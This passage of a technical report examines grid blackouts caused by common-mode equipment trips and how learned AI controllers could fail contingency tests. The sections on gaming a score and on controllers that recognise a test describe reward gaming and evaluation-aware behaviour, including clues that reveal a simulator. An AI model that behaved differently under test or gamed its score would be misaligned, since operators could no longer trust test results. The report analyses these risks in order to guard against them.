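About 700 MW of this tripped because inverters calculated that frequency had fallen below 57 Hz, the level at which they were set to disconnect immediately. The grid's actual frequency never fell below 59.8 Hz. A device that measures frequency over a very short period can easily make this error. One cycle lasts 16.7 milliseconds at 60 Hz and 17.5 milliseconds at 57 Hz, so a fault that distorts the waveform and lengthens a single cycle by 0.9 milliseconds looks like a drop below 57 Hz. Most of the remaining generation was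 lost because inverters stopped producing power when voltage dipped, then took time to recover.

Losing one line to a fault is among the most ordinary events in the planning table, but planners' models did not include these inverter responses. The manufacturer added a delay before the inverters could trip on low frequency, which fixed one shared flaw but left others in place. In October 2017, faults caused by another fire led to the loss of about 900 MW of solar generation. None of that loss came from misread frequency; it was caused by low voltage and brief voltage spikes.

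### A wind farm and small generators in Britain

The 2019 power cuts in Britain began with a lightning strike, according to the grid operator's technical report. Within about a second, the Hornsea offshore wind farm lost 737 MW and the Little Barford gas plant lost a 244 MW steam turbine. About 150 MW of small generators also tripped. Their relays, which disconnect a generator when it seems to be cut off from the main grid, had reacted to a sudden shift in the voltage waveform.

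Relays at other small generators trip when frequency changes faster than 0.125 Hz per second. With about 210,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy on the grid, the formula for the initial rate of change gives:

loss of 1,000 MW: 50 × 1,000 / (2 × 210,000) = 0.119 Hz per second

loss of 1,131 MW: 50 × 1,131 / (2 × 210,000) = 0.135 Hz per second

The grid could therefore lose its largest single source of power without setting off these relays, so it would have passed an N-1 check. The actual loss was slightly larger, and the relays disconnected about 350 MW more. Little Barford's two gas turbines then failed, bringing the total loss to nearly 1,900 MW.

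Hornsea's controls failed during the event. Lightning caused a small voltage dip, the wind farm's reactive power controls began to oscillate, and its turbines shut themselves down. Recordings showed smaller oscillations about ten minutes earlier. Because the turbines shared a control design, hundreds of megawatts spread across many machines behaved like a single faulty unit.

In another example of shared software, about 60 trains of two closely related models stopped when frequency fell to about 49 Hz. Drivers could restart some of them, but every train updated to a newer version of the software had to wait for a technician.

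### Rising voltage in Spain and Portugal

The Iberian blackout began with too much voltage, and a larger power reserve would not have prevented it. ENTSO-E's investigation identified three groups of trips within about 21 seconds, which removed 355 MW near Granada, 727 MW near Badajoz and 928 MW across several provinces. Their total of about 2,000 MW was well below the 3,000 MW loss that continental Europe's fastest reserves are sized to cover. ENTSO-E's final report attributes the blackout to several interacting causes, including gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power.

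Many Spanish renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output. Suppose a plant producing 100 MW absorbs 20 megavars, which helps hold voltage down. If its output falls to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10 megavars, even if voltage is already too high. When high voltage trips the plant, it absorbs nothing, so voltage rises further and trips other plants.

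Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV network, only 5 kV below the 440 kV at which generators could disconnect. Near Granada, protection on the lower-voltage side of a transformer tripped while the 400 kV side was still within its limit.

Meeting the N-1 criterion beforehand would therefore not have shown that Spain's grid could withstand a series of trips. Engineers running an N-1 study could remove the 355 MW near Granada and find every flow and voltage acceptable if they assumed that all other plants stayed connected. To predict the next trip, they would have needed those plants' real protection settings and a second-by-second simulation of voltage.

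### Data centres in Virginia

The Virginia event began with badly tightened bolts, according to preliminary findings in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). The bolts apparently overheated a sleeve that held part of a conductor on a 230 kV line, and the conductor pulled free. Protection opened the line at 07:56:09, then reclosed it several times, which is normal practice because many faults clear by themselves. This fault persisted, so each reclosing caused another voltage dip, which protection ended within two or three cycles.

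At 07:56:33, data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to their own generators. NERC's review of a similar event in July 2024 found that many backup systems were set to switch over after three voltage dips in one minute. The same setting would explain why these data centres stayed connected through the first dip and disconnected 24 seconds later.

With so much load gone, voltage rose, and another 1,099 MW disconnected about a minute later. This is the same feedback as in Spain, with load leaving instead of generation. (The two figures add up to more than the 3,800 MW total because all of them are approximate.)

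Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, points out that each backup system worked as configured, but all of them acted at once. Testing each data centre separately would have found nothing wrong. Frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, and PJM brought its area control error back within its limit in nine minutes, compared with the 30 minutes that NERC allows. McLaughlin (2026), in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*, reported voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago and flickering lights in northern Virginia.

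The event also exposed a gap in the planning rules. Planners may not cut load elsewhere after the loss of a single line, except in narrow circumstances. But NERC's definition of the restricted load loss excludes customers who disconnect themselves, so the 3,800 MW that disconnected by itself after this fault did not break the rule, though a plan to cut that much load would have.

This behaviour had occurred before. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, about 1,500 MW had disconnected in the same area in July 2024 and again in February 2025. NERC's *Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) papers report numerous losses of this kind in Texas and the eastern grid since 2022, which planning studies had not predicted.

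### From the first event to a binding rule

Regulators' main response has been to require ride-through, meaning that equipment must stay connected through brief disturbances in voltage or frequency.

| | Inverters | Data centres and other computational loads |
|---|---|---|
| Event from which the time is counted | 16 August 2016 | 10 July 2024 |
| FERC orders new standards | 19 October 2023 | 16 July 2026 |
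| FERC approves a national ride-through standard | 24 July 2025 | Not by early December 2026 |
| Time from event to approval | 8 years 11 months | Nearly 2 years 5 months so far |

NERC first relied on alerts and guidance for inverters. PJM and its members adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines in 2019. An older NERC standard restricted generators' protection settings but did not require inverters to keep supplying power through a disturbance.

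FERC finally ordered a broader set of standards in Order No. 901. New York's reliability council (NYSRC, 2026) reports that 21 months later, in Order No. 909, FERC approved the resulting ride-through standard, PRC-029-1. A revised version passed a ballot in July 2026, and in August Texas RE listed new guidance on when enforcers could use discretion in applying the original.

Better models took even longer. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) approved rules for checking inverter models against the equipment's documented design and settings (verification) and for checking simulated behaviour against measurements (validation). Planners must also compare their model of the whole system with the system's real behaviour at least every 24 months. In August 2026, ten years after Blue Cut, the related standards for operating and planning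 studies were still going through NERC's approval process.

The response to data centres has been faster. NERC formed a task force three months after the July 2024 event and issued its first alert in September 2025 (Lauby, 2026, *NERC Large Load Actions*). In a stronger alert on 4 May 2026, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), NERC asks planners to collect the settings of backup power systems, represent them in simulations, and add the combined loss of many data centres to their contingency files where that loss would breach planning criteria. This comes close to listing a common-mode failure as a contingency. However, companies only had to acknowledge the alert and report on their progress, and they face no penalty for ignoring its advice.

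Six days before the July 2026 event, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) required NERC to file its first standards by 31 December and a plan for the next ones by 1 March 2027. NERC (2026) put five drafts out for comment until 18 September. Three were new standards, covering studies and modelling data, operational data and communications, and protection and disturbance monitoring. The other two revised existing standards on connecting facilities to the grid. According to Meier's *NERC Computational Load Update* (2026), the drafts would require model data to be updated at least every 13 months and after significant changes to a site.

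The standards passed their final ballot in October. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November. NERC's first phase sets no minimum ride-through requirement, though Wharton expects one in 2027. Even after FERC approves the first phase, a data centre could report its settings accurately and still disconnect too easily because of them.

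PJM's proposal would fill that gap in its own region. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) gives a proposed start date of 16 January 2027, two and a half years after the July 2024 event. Existing sites would have at least another year to comply. Texas has already adopted a ride-through rule, and Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* describes a draft NERC white paper that recommends that rule as a baseline for the rest of the continent.

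A size threshold may recreate the problem that Britain had with small generators. In May, NERC's draft criteria covered sites of at least 20 MW connected at 60 kV. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that by October the proposed thresholds had risen to 50 MW and 100 kV. A hundred separate 40 MW sites with the same backup settings would not be covered, even though they could disconnect 4,000 MW together.

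### What this means for a fleet run by one AI model

A contingency list for such a fleet should group sites by location and also by shared features, such as the software version, the training data, the source of measurements and the server that sends commands. Each group needs a size in megawatts, as the controller's own fault did in the worked specification. By the same arithmetic, no more than 500 MW of batteries should run the same software version on a grid secured against a 1,000 MW loss.

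Buying from several suppliers would reduce the risk of controllers failing together less than it appears to. Virginia's data centres had different owners and still disconnected from the grid at the same time. Two neural-network controllers trained on the same inaccurate simulator could also make the same mistake. Engineers would have to test whether both fail on the same disturbances before counting them as separate risks.

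The ordinary contingency list still matters, because the triggers in California, Britain and Virginia included faults that planners already study. The studies lacked an accurate account of how other equipment would respond. For a frozen controller, engineers can run the neural network itself in the simulation, which may be more accurate than the simplified models they have used for inverters. They would have to repeat the studies after each retraining. It took nearly nine years to get a binding ride-through standard for inverters, and a supplier could retrain a controller many times in that period.

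AI controllers differ from inverters and relays in several ways, some of which favour AI. An engineer who knows to look for a 57 Hz trip setting can read it in a manual and change it. A neural network has no comparable list of settings, and its response may depend on a combination of measurements that nobody thought to test. However, copies of one network receive different local measurements, so they may not all fail together, whereas relays with identical settings respond identically to the same signal.

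Distance also limited some of the real events. The California and Virginia faults affected mainly nearby equipment because a voltage dip weakens as it spreads. Frequency is nearly the same across a whole grid, so a flaw in how a battery controller responds to frequency could appear at every site at once. A bad command from a central server could also affect every site at once, even with no disturbance on the grid.

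Software is easier to repair remotely than relays. Britain needed about three years to change the settings on its small generators, while a supplier might update a battery fleet overnight. The same update channel could spread a new fault just as quickly. Updating a tenth of a 500 MW fleet first would limit a faulty version to a 100 MW swing. But a grid that loses a large generator 20 times a year would lose only one or two in the first month, so a fault that appears only after such a loss could easily go unnoticed before the other sites are updated.

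## Which failures of learned and adaptive controllers can pass a contingency test?

A contingency test removes a piece of equipment and checks that the grid stays within its limits. A learned controller can pass this test and still fail when something else changes, such as the grid's inertia, the errors in its measurements or the behaviour of other controllers. *Learning to control in power systems* (Dobbe, Hidalgo-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) connects failures like these to AI safety research. It applies four problems from that field to frequency regulation and the control of local distribution networks, and shows ways to reduce them.

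AI safety researchers sort accidents by cause. A system may have the wrong objective, or one that is impractical to check often. It may also do damage while it is learning, or meet conditions that its training did not cover. Any of these can happen while every line and generator is working.

Operators have given learned controllers little direct authority so far, so most of the evidence comes from simulations or other fields.

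| Failure | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Conditions differ from training | Simulated grids |
| Controller games its score | Simulations outside power grids |
| Small measurement errors cause large command errors | Simulated grids |
| Risk moves to unlisted events | Blackout records, and simulated grids without learned controllers |
| Controller changes after approval | Neural networks in other fields |
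| Controllers destabilise one another | Simple calculations, and conventional controls on real grids |
| Controller recognises tests | Language models outside power grids |

### Conditions that differ from training

Distribution shift is a change in operating conditions that takes a controller outside the data on which it was trained. Inertia is a good example because it determines how far each megawatt moves the frequency. Suppose a controller measures the frequency error at regular steps and each time orders enough power to remove 80% of it. If the grid's inertia falls to a third, the same order moves the frequency three times as far and removes 240% of the error:

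error after one step = (1 − 2.4) × error = −1.4 × error

A frequency 0.10 Hz below target ends up 0.14 Hz above it, then 0.196 Hz below, and each swing is 40% larger than the last. (Governors and motors would damp these swings somewhat.)

In 2019, Hidalgo-Gonzalez, Henriquez-Auba and colleagues found an instability of this kind on a simulated 12-bus grid (*Frequency Regulation using Data-Driven Controllers in Power Grids with Variable Inertia*). They calculated the ideal response to 400 disturbances while inertia varied, then fitted a single fixed controller to those responses. The controller was stable at nine of the ten inertia levels and unstable at the lowest, which corresponds to a grid with about 2% conventional generation. In one run, the frequency became unstable when inertia dropped to that level for about 0.4 seconds, then settled once inertia rose again.

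A conventional controller tuned for higher inertia also became unstable in the same run, so the fault was not specific to learning. The training runs could reach the lowest inertia level, so that level was not new to the learned controller. The controller used one set of gains for all ten inertia levels, and gains that work well on average can work badly at one level. Adding a response to the rate of change of frequency made it stable at all ten levels, although its peak frequency deviation at the lowest level was about twice that of a controller designed for that level. Feng, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *Stability-Constrained Learning for Frequency Regulation in Power Grids with Variable Inertia*, later designed a learned controller to remain stable as inertia varies.

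Other simulations test unfamiliar conditions more directly. On a grid with higher inertia, Shamseldein's safety checks rejected almost every command from the trained controller. Malik describes learned grid controllers as brittle under rare disturbances and poor at handling network layouts absent from their training. *RL2Grid* (Donti, 2025) tested popular reinforcement learning methods on tasks designed with grid operators and concluded that physical systems such as power grids need new algorithms.

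A controller can also cause the shift itself. If it uses batteries to hold frequency steady, the operator can run fewer conventional power stations overnight, which lowers inertia and moves the grid away from the conditions in which the controller learned. Manoharan's cost-minimising controller had a similar effect, and a screening threshold calibrated under the previous controller went over budget.

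The usual contingency analysis would not reveal the effect of a loss of inertia because it calculates only the power flows after the grid settles, which don't depend on inertia. A dynamic study would reveal it only if engineers ran the study with the lower inertia. They can cover this case by including a tested range of inertia in X, the specification's set of permitted starting states, and handing control to the fallback outside that range.

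### Gaming a score

A controller games its score when it raises the score while worsening the performance the score was meant to measure. CPS1, NERC's yearly balancing score, would be easy to game because an area scores higher when its error opposes the frequency error, even if the area overcorrects.

Take the area from the earlier examples, with a frequency bias of −50. Frequency is 0.01 Hz high, and the controller charges its batteries until area control error (ACE) is −50 MW:

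CF = (−50 / 500) × 0.01 / 0.018² = −3.09

CPS1 = (2 + 3.09) × 100% = 509%

A minute with no error scores only 200%. Offsetting the minute that scored −726% in the earlier example took nine minutes without error, but three minutes of overcorrection are enough. NERC's 30-minute limit on ACE does not prevent this, because it restricts only errors that make the frequency worse.

Overcorrecting helps the grid in that minute, but CPS1 doesn't measure the battery wear caused by the extra cycling. If the fleet moved an extra 50 MW around the clock, charging half the time and discharging the other half, it would discharge an extra 600 MWh a day, or 0.4 full cycles of a 1,500 MWh fleet.

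The controller could also let its stored energy run down. A fleet with 20 MWh left can still offer 300 MW of reserve, but for at most four minutes. It would pass an N-1 study that counts reserve in megawatts. The energy clause in the worked specification would catch this failure, but the specification has no clause for wear.

The best evidence that learned controllers exploit flawed scores comes from outside power grids. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* tested agents in four simulated environments with such scores. More capable agents usually scored higher but did worse at the intended task. Sometimes an agent's behaviour changed abruptly once its capability passed a threshold, and its performance on the intended task dropped sharply. If balancing controllers behave similarly, an operator can't assume that a larger neural network will behave as well as the smaller one it replaces.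 The operator would also need to track quantities outside the score, such as battery cycling and the energy held in reserve.

### Small errors in measurements

Grid measurements always contain small errors, and a controller with many inputs can turn them into a large error in its command. Suppose a controller reads 100 meters and changes its command by 1 MW, up or down, for each 1% change in a reading. If every reading is wrong by 5% in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel, and the command is typically wrong by about √100 × 5, or 50 MW. In the worst case, every error pushes the command the same way, and the command is wrong by 500 MW.

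Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, searched for such combinations. Their program changed each measurement slightly up and down to see which direction distorted the command more. It then moved all the measurements in the harmful directions, by at most 5%. The program could do this by feeding the neural network inputs and observing its commands, without knowing its internals, and the search took less than half a second per step.

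The tested controllers regulated voltage on a 39-bus grid by adjusting generators and batteries. The table shows the average penalty for energy losses, overloaded lines and voltage violations, so lower is better. PPO and A2C are common reinforcement learning methods.

| Controller | Exact measurements | Random errors | Errors chosen to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, using a simplified grid model | 1.41 | 1.55 | 2.44 |
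| Learned with PPO | 2.91 | 1.72 | 15.44 |
| Learned with A2C | 1.42 | 2.22 | 8.21 |

The harmful errors raised the learned controllers' penalties more than fivefold and the conventional controller's by about 70%. On a smaller grid, the harmful errors caused a learned controller to charge a battery at peak demand and overload a line. Results varied widely from run to run, and the PPO controller did better with random errors than with exact measurements, so small differences in the table mean little.

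Probably only an attacker would line up the errors this precisely. Ordinary meter noise is more like the errors in the random column, where the learned controllers performed fairly well. A shared calibration fault could fall between the two, because it can shift many readings in the same direction.

Learned models that check the grid have the same weakness, as Parker's 2026 search for misleading inputs showed.

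A controller with this weakness can pass an N-1 test because contingency analysis starts from the state estimate and assumes it is correct. Engineers could repeat each contingency with random measurement errors and with errors chosen to cause harm. Testing with random errors alone would have made the controllers in the table look much safer than they were.

### Risk that moves to unlisted events

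A controller could have accurate measurements, familiar conditions and a well-designed score, and still make the grid less safe while passing every listed contingency. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The contingency list stays the same however the controller dispatches the grid.
2. An optimiser uses up any margin that saves money and that no listed event requires.
3. Some unlisted events become more likely or more damaging as those margins shrink.
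4. Optimising against the list therefore cuts costs and keeps every listed event within limits, but raises the risk from unlisted events.

The first premise is true of NERC's planning table but less true of European operations, where the list can change with the weather. Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, found that bad weather significantly increases outage rates and interacts with cascading.

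The second premise is true only where keeping a margin raises the cost of dispatch. Very few constraints ever limited the cheapest dispatch on Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi's test networks, so most lines keep spare capacity because using it would not save money.

*Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) supports the third premise. When a heavily loaded line fails, more power moves to neighbouring lines, and nearby protection devices are more likely to fail. Operators also have fewer options and are under more stress.

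On the three-line grid, imports of 900 MW and 1,000 MW both pass the N-1 test, and importing 1,000 MW saves $3,000 an hour, or about $26 million a year. After one line trips, each remaining line carries 450 MW at the lower import level and 500 MW at the higher one. Suppose that a second line then trips 1% of the time at 450 MW and 3% of the time at 500 MW, and that this blacks out the whole 1,500 MW area for ten hours. With two initial line trips a year, the higher import level loses an average of 600 MWh more supply each year. If each lost megawatt-hour costs customers $10,000, the extra loss is $6 million a year, and the saving is worth the risk. But if a second line tripped 10% of the time at 500 MW, the extra loss would be $27 million a year, which is more than the saving.

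An N-1 test gives the same result in both cases because it doesn't estimate these probabilities. The argument therefore doesn't show that operators should keep every margin. As Florin Capitanescu writes, securing a grid against every possible contingency would cost too much, if it were physically possible. The danger is that an optimiser can reduce a margin to save money without anyone having compared the saving with the added risk.

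Carlson and Doyle describe the same effect in other designed systems in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*. Their models become robust to the hazards they were designed for and hypersensitive to others. In the usual example, a forest manager places firebreaks to suit where sparks normally land, and the forest burns badly when the pattern of sparks changes. According to *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, a design that avoids total ruin is more robust even when the optimisation contains no errors. These models are very simple, so they support the direction of the effect but not its size on a grid.

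### What learning adds to conventional optimisation

Optimising against a list of contingencies moves risk to unlisted events, and conventional software can do this as thoroughly as a neural network. Security-constrained optimal power flow (SCOPF) already does it. In the three-line example, SCOPF imports exactly 1,000 MW because no constraint requires a lower figure, such as 990 MW.

Learning makes the problem harder to see and may extend it to margins that SCOPF cannot use, because SCOPF can only exploit quantities in its equations. A controller that learns by trial and error may also exploit stored energy, timing or errors in the simulator. For example, NERC's frequency response score excludes roughly the first 20 seconds after a disturbance, so a controller trained on it could reduce battery wear by waiting 15 seconds to respond, long after the frequency had reached its lowest point.

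SCOPF also reports which constraints limited its solution and how much each one added to the operating cost, so an operator can see which margins the solution has used. A neural network outputs only commands, and it may issue hundreds between security assessments.

One remedy is to make the contingency list depend on the controller. Peter and Korkali (2024), in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, set an automated opponent against a learned controller on a simulated grid and used the contest to screen combinations of failures. They focused mainly on cyber attacks, but engineers could also use the method to search for the accidents that a given controller handles worst. They would have to repeat the search after retraining the controller, because the new version may have different weaknesses.

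### How grids drift towards their limits

Even without AI, grids may have been moving towards their limits for decades. Dobson and colleagues argue that two slow, opposing pressures cause a grid to settle near a critical point at which failures spread easily. When a grid is lightly loaded, it has few blackouts, so it is economical to send more power through it. As the load grows, blackouts become more common and prompt upgrades.

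They measure the spread by λ, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. Below 1, a cascade eventually dies out, and in the simplest version of the model:

average total failures from one initial failure = 1 / (1 − λ)

The total is 2 when λ is 0.5, 10 when λ is 0.9, and 100 when λ is 0.99. A small increase in loading can therefore raise the total sharply near the critical point. An N-1 test covers only the first failure, so it reveals little about how a cascade would spread once several elements were out.

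Blackout records from several countries are consistent with this account. Blackouts become rarer with size, but only slowly. If a blackout ten times as large is about a tenth as likely, large and small blackouts contribute about equally to the expected loss. The risk from very large blackouts would be negligible if failures were independent.

The same paper warns that some ways of suppressing small blackouts could eventually increase the risk of large ones. A good balancing controller might indirectly have the same effect by preventing minor overloads, which would make heavier loading look safe and remove some of the incidents that lead to upgrades.

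The N-1 criterion does not stop the drift, because traders and operators can use the margin it creates. Ren, Dobson and Carreras (2008), in *Long-Term Effect of the n-1 Criterion on Cascading Line Outages*, compare this to widening a road, which reduces congestion only until traffic grows to fill it. They simulated a 118-bus grid with growing load, upgrading any line that would have failed an N-1 test. The grid settled into a steady long-term pattern of cascading outages.

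These simulations use a model called OPA, which simplifies power flows and leaves out many causes of cascades, including voltage problems. Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues have since validated it on a detailed model of the western North American grid (*Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network*). The blackout records alone can't prove the explanation, because Carlson and Doyle derive a similar pattern of sizes from deliberate optimisation. None of the simulations described here includes a learned controller. They make it plausible that better control would lead people to use up the margin it creates, but they don't measure how quickly that would happen.

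### Controllers that keep learning

An adaptive controller keeps changing after engineers approve it, so the version in service may not be the one that passed the contingency study. Chen and colleagues point out that safety-critical processes have historically been static, with each cycle running like the last. In an adaptive process, the outcome of one run can change what happens in the next, often without a person involved.

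Retraining may also erode the controller's ability to handle rare events. Suppose it retrains on the last 30 days of data, with one measurement every four seconds, for a total of 648,000 samples. A large generator trip that takes a minute to settle accounts for 15 of them. On a grid with 20 such trips a year at random times, there is about a 19% chance that the 30 days contain none. Training on this data improves the controller's response to ordinary fluctuations but does almost nothing to preserve its response to a trip.

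Neural networks often lose old abilities when they train on new data, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The effect is well documented in other fields. It is still a prediction for balancing controllers, but the arithmetic gives good reason to expect it.

A controller that learns in service also tries commands whose effects are uncertain. Xie notes that the safety boundaries of reinforcement learning during exploration and online adaptation remain unclear.

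Engineers could require each update to pass the full contingency study before it takes control, and could permanently keep past disturbances in the training data. The controller would then be a series of frozen versions, each with its own test record. It would adapt more slowly, perhaps weekly instead of continuously, but that seems a small drawback compared with the benefit of knowing what is running.

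### Controllers that destabilise one another

Several controllers can be unstable together even if each is safe alone. The controller that removes 80% of the frequency error at each step works well by itself. If three suppliers install one each and all three respond to the same frequency, their combined correction is 240% of the error. The error then changes sign and grows by 40% at every step, as it did when one controller ran on a grid with a third of the inertia.

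An N-1 test would make this grid look safer than it is. Removing one of the three controllers leaves two, which together remove 160% of the error:

error after one step = (1 − 1.6) × error = −0.6 × error

The frequency still overshoots, but the swings die out. The grid is unstable only when everything is in service. A dynamic simulation of all three controllers together would show the problem immediately, but approval tests of each controller separately would not.

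Engineers avoid this in conventional governors by giving each one a modest, known share of the response. Controllers that learn can change their shares. If one learns that the others usually correct most of the error, it may reduce its own response and then react too weakly when an outage removes the others. Two suppliers that retrain their controllers in alternate weeks could keep undoing each other's adjustments.

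Careful design can prevent some of these problems. Yuan and colleagues proved that learned controllers acting separately can keep a grid stable if they meet certain conditions, but a mixed fleet from several suppliers might not meet them. Conventional controls have oscillated on real grids, as at the Hornsea wind farm in 2019, but the evidence that groups of learning controllers are a risk still comes mostly from calculations like the one above.

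### Controllers that recognise a test

A balancing controller built on a general-purpose language model may also recognise when engineers are testing it. If it behaves differently in tests, even a long record of good results may not predict its behaviour in service. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) surveyed such systems in power grids and three other fields, and found that all four lack field-specific safety guarantees for changed conditions or manipulated inputs.

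During evaluations in other fields, language models have sometimes written that they suspected they were being tested. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently. But if a model respects every limit in a simulator, we can't tell from the results alone whether it is well behaved or responding to the test.

A grid simulator contains many clues that it is not a real grid. Its load may follow a familiar public data set, its meters may never fail, and its generators may always trip at the start of a run. Even shadow operation on live data is easy to recognize, because the batteries' measured output does not change when the controller orders 100 MW of discharge.

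Engineers can remove some of these clues by replaying real disturbances with their original noise and gaps. They can also compare the controller's commands in service with its commands in tests under similar conditions. A trial that gives the controller real authority over 10 MW removes the clue in shadow operation, because the batteries respond to its commands. But the model could still detect that its authority was small, and good behaviour at 10 MW would not guarantee good behaviour at 500 MW.

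## Which existing rules would apply to an AI controller, and what do they leave out?

Many of these failures happen while every line and generator is working, so contingency tests, which simulate the loss of equipment, don't cover them. Other rules cover how grid companies approve automatic controls, change their software, check their data and train the people in charge. A learned balancing controller would fall under some of these rules, but the North American rule that requires the closest look at how an automatic scheme behaves would probably exempt it.

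### Remedial action schemes

A remedial action scheme (RAS), such as one that trips a generator when a line fails, is the closest precedent for an AI controller. It acts without waiting for a person, and a wrong action can do as much harm as the failure it guards against.

NERC's *PRC-012-2* (2023), which FERC approved in 2017, requires the owner of a new scheme to send its design, settings and supporting studies to the reliability coordinator before putting the scheme into service. The coordinator normally has four months to review them, and the owner must resolve every reliability issue before the coordinator approves the scheme. NERC chose the coordinator because it has the widest view of the grid and is less likely than other companies to have a stake in the scheme.

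Two of the tests suit an AI controller well:

- Inadvertent operation: if one component malfunctions and the scheme acts when it shouldn't, the grid must remain stable, failures must not cascade, and flows and voltages must stay within limits.
- Failure to operate: if one component fails when the scheme is needed, the grid must still meet the planning requirements for the event that the scheme was designed to handle.

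The battery fleet in the worked specification would fail the first test with its full 750 MW range, because a full swing could overload the three lines, but it would just pass with the 500 MW cap. However, the test sets no limit on frequency, which a balancing controller affects most. If the fleet were connected where no line was near its limit, a 1,500 MW swing might pass even though it took frequency below 49.2 Hz, unless the reviewer counted that as instability.

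The second test would affect the operator who imported 1,100 MW because the batteries could respond to a line trip. If the controller ran on one server, that server's failure would leave the lines overloaded. A backup server would solve this, but two servers running the same neural network could produce the same error. The coordinator decides which parts of a scheme count as components, so it could already count the trained network as one.

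After a scheme is approved, a planning coordinator must check at least every five years that it still works and doesn't interact badly with other schemes and controls. The owner must run a functional test at least every six years. It must also analyse each operation, or failure to operate, within 120 days to determine whether the scheme responded as designed and whether it had unintended effects. Schemes that can't contribute to cascading or instability count as "limited impact". They are exempt from the two component tests and need a functional test only every twelve years.

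### Would an AI controller count as one?

Most of an AI controller's work would not count as a remedial action scheme. NERC's *"Remedial Action Scheme" Definition Development* (2014) lists automatic generation control (AGC) and governors among the exclusions from the definition. The drafting team worried that the older, broader definition could have covered ordinary voltage regulators and forced their owners to meet rules on component failure.

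The exclusion depends on what a system does. A control-room computer running AGC is exempt, but if engineers also configure it to detect a predetermined condition and take corrective action, that function is a RAS. The battery controller's routine frequency regulation would be exempt, but an automatic discharge after one of the three lines trips would need a review.

It may be impossible to separate the two in a neural network, because the same network turns all the measurements into one command and may have learned to respond to line trips without anyone designing it to. A practical test would be whether the operator's security study relies on that response. If imports are higher because the batteries will respond to a trip, the response deserves a review even if nobody programmed it.

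Another exclusion covers automatic sequences that an operator starts by hand. NERC's drafting team reasoned that the operator makes the decision and can carry out the steps manually if the sequence fails. This reasoning makes sense for a familiar switching sequence, but the exclusion could also let a company avoid the review by adding an approval button to an AI controller. If the controller produces new set-points for 48 generators, the operator may be unable to judge them in time or work out a replacement by hand.

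### What a reviewer could not examine

Under NERC's checklist, the coordinator confirms that the scheme's logic connects the right actions with the right conditions. In a conventional scheme, an engineer can trace this on a diagram. A neural network has no such diagram, so the coordinator would have to rely on simulations and mathematical bounds like those described earlier. The coordinator could examine the power cap, the safety filter and the fallback controller in the usual way, which is a strong reason to make safety depend on them.

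Owners need a new review when they change a scheme's logic, except to correct errors, but not when they only change a trigger level. In NERC's example, if a scheme becomes active when the flow on two lines exceeds 500 MW, its owner can lower that level to 450 MW without a review. An engineer can see exactly what that change does. Retraining a neural network changes its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and new weights can change its response to any condition. Treating weights as settings like the trigger level would therefore be a poor reading of the rule, but a supplier could argue for it.

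If retraining counts as a change of logic, the review timetable is too slow for it. A controller retrained weekly would go through about 17 versions during one four-month review, and about 260 between five-yearly evaluations.

### Would new weights register as a change?

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover cyber security. One of them, *CIP-010-4*, the version now in force, is meant to prevent and detect unauthorised changes to computer systems that could disturb the grid. The owner keeps a baseline, a record of each system's operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches, and must authorise any change to it. For some changes, the owner must also verify who supplied the software and that nobody has tampered with it, if there is a way to do so (Ferris, 2025, *CIP-010-4 R1*).

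Whether new weights count depends largely on how they arrive.

| How the weights change | Would the baseline change? |
|---|---|
| The supplier issues a new version of the installed program | Yes |
| The same program loads a new data file | Perhaps not, unless the owner records the file as software |
| The supplier updates a model on its own servers | Probably not |
| The controller adjusts its own weights in service | Probably not, because nobody installs anything |

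*AI Change Management for Utilities*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, makes a similar point about updates from suppliers. It suggests that utilities ask which changes to models, prompts, data sources, integrations, permissions and supplier features can alter an AI tool's behaviour. The list is useful because a controller could behave differently after someone connects it to a new weather forecast, even if its weights stay the same.

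Whether CIP-010 applies also depends on the fleet's size. It covers systems that NERC's rules class as high or medium impact, and a control centre that runs only generation usually reaches medium impact at 1,500 MW. A company operating the 750 MW battery fleet from its own control centre could therefore fall below the threshold, even though a fault could swing the fleet's output by 1,500 MW without a cap.

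Even the full process checks a change for cyber security, not for its effect on the grid. Weights can be authentic, untampered and properly authorised and still make the controller unstable when inertia is low.

The next version, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, will put more weight on what a change does by requiring owners to authorise changes that alter the behaviour of cyber security controls. It is one of 11 revised CIP standards that FERC approved in March in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). They take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). The same idea would work well for an AI controller if the test were whether a change alters its commands. Engineers could run the old and new versions of the controller on the same 10,000 recorded grid conditions and examine every case in which the commands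 differ by more than, say, 10 MW.

The revised standard could also work against close supervision. Owners can use records that authorise a system to make changes automatically as evidence, and one such record might cover a whole year of weekly retraining.

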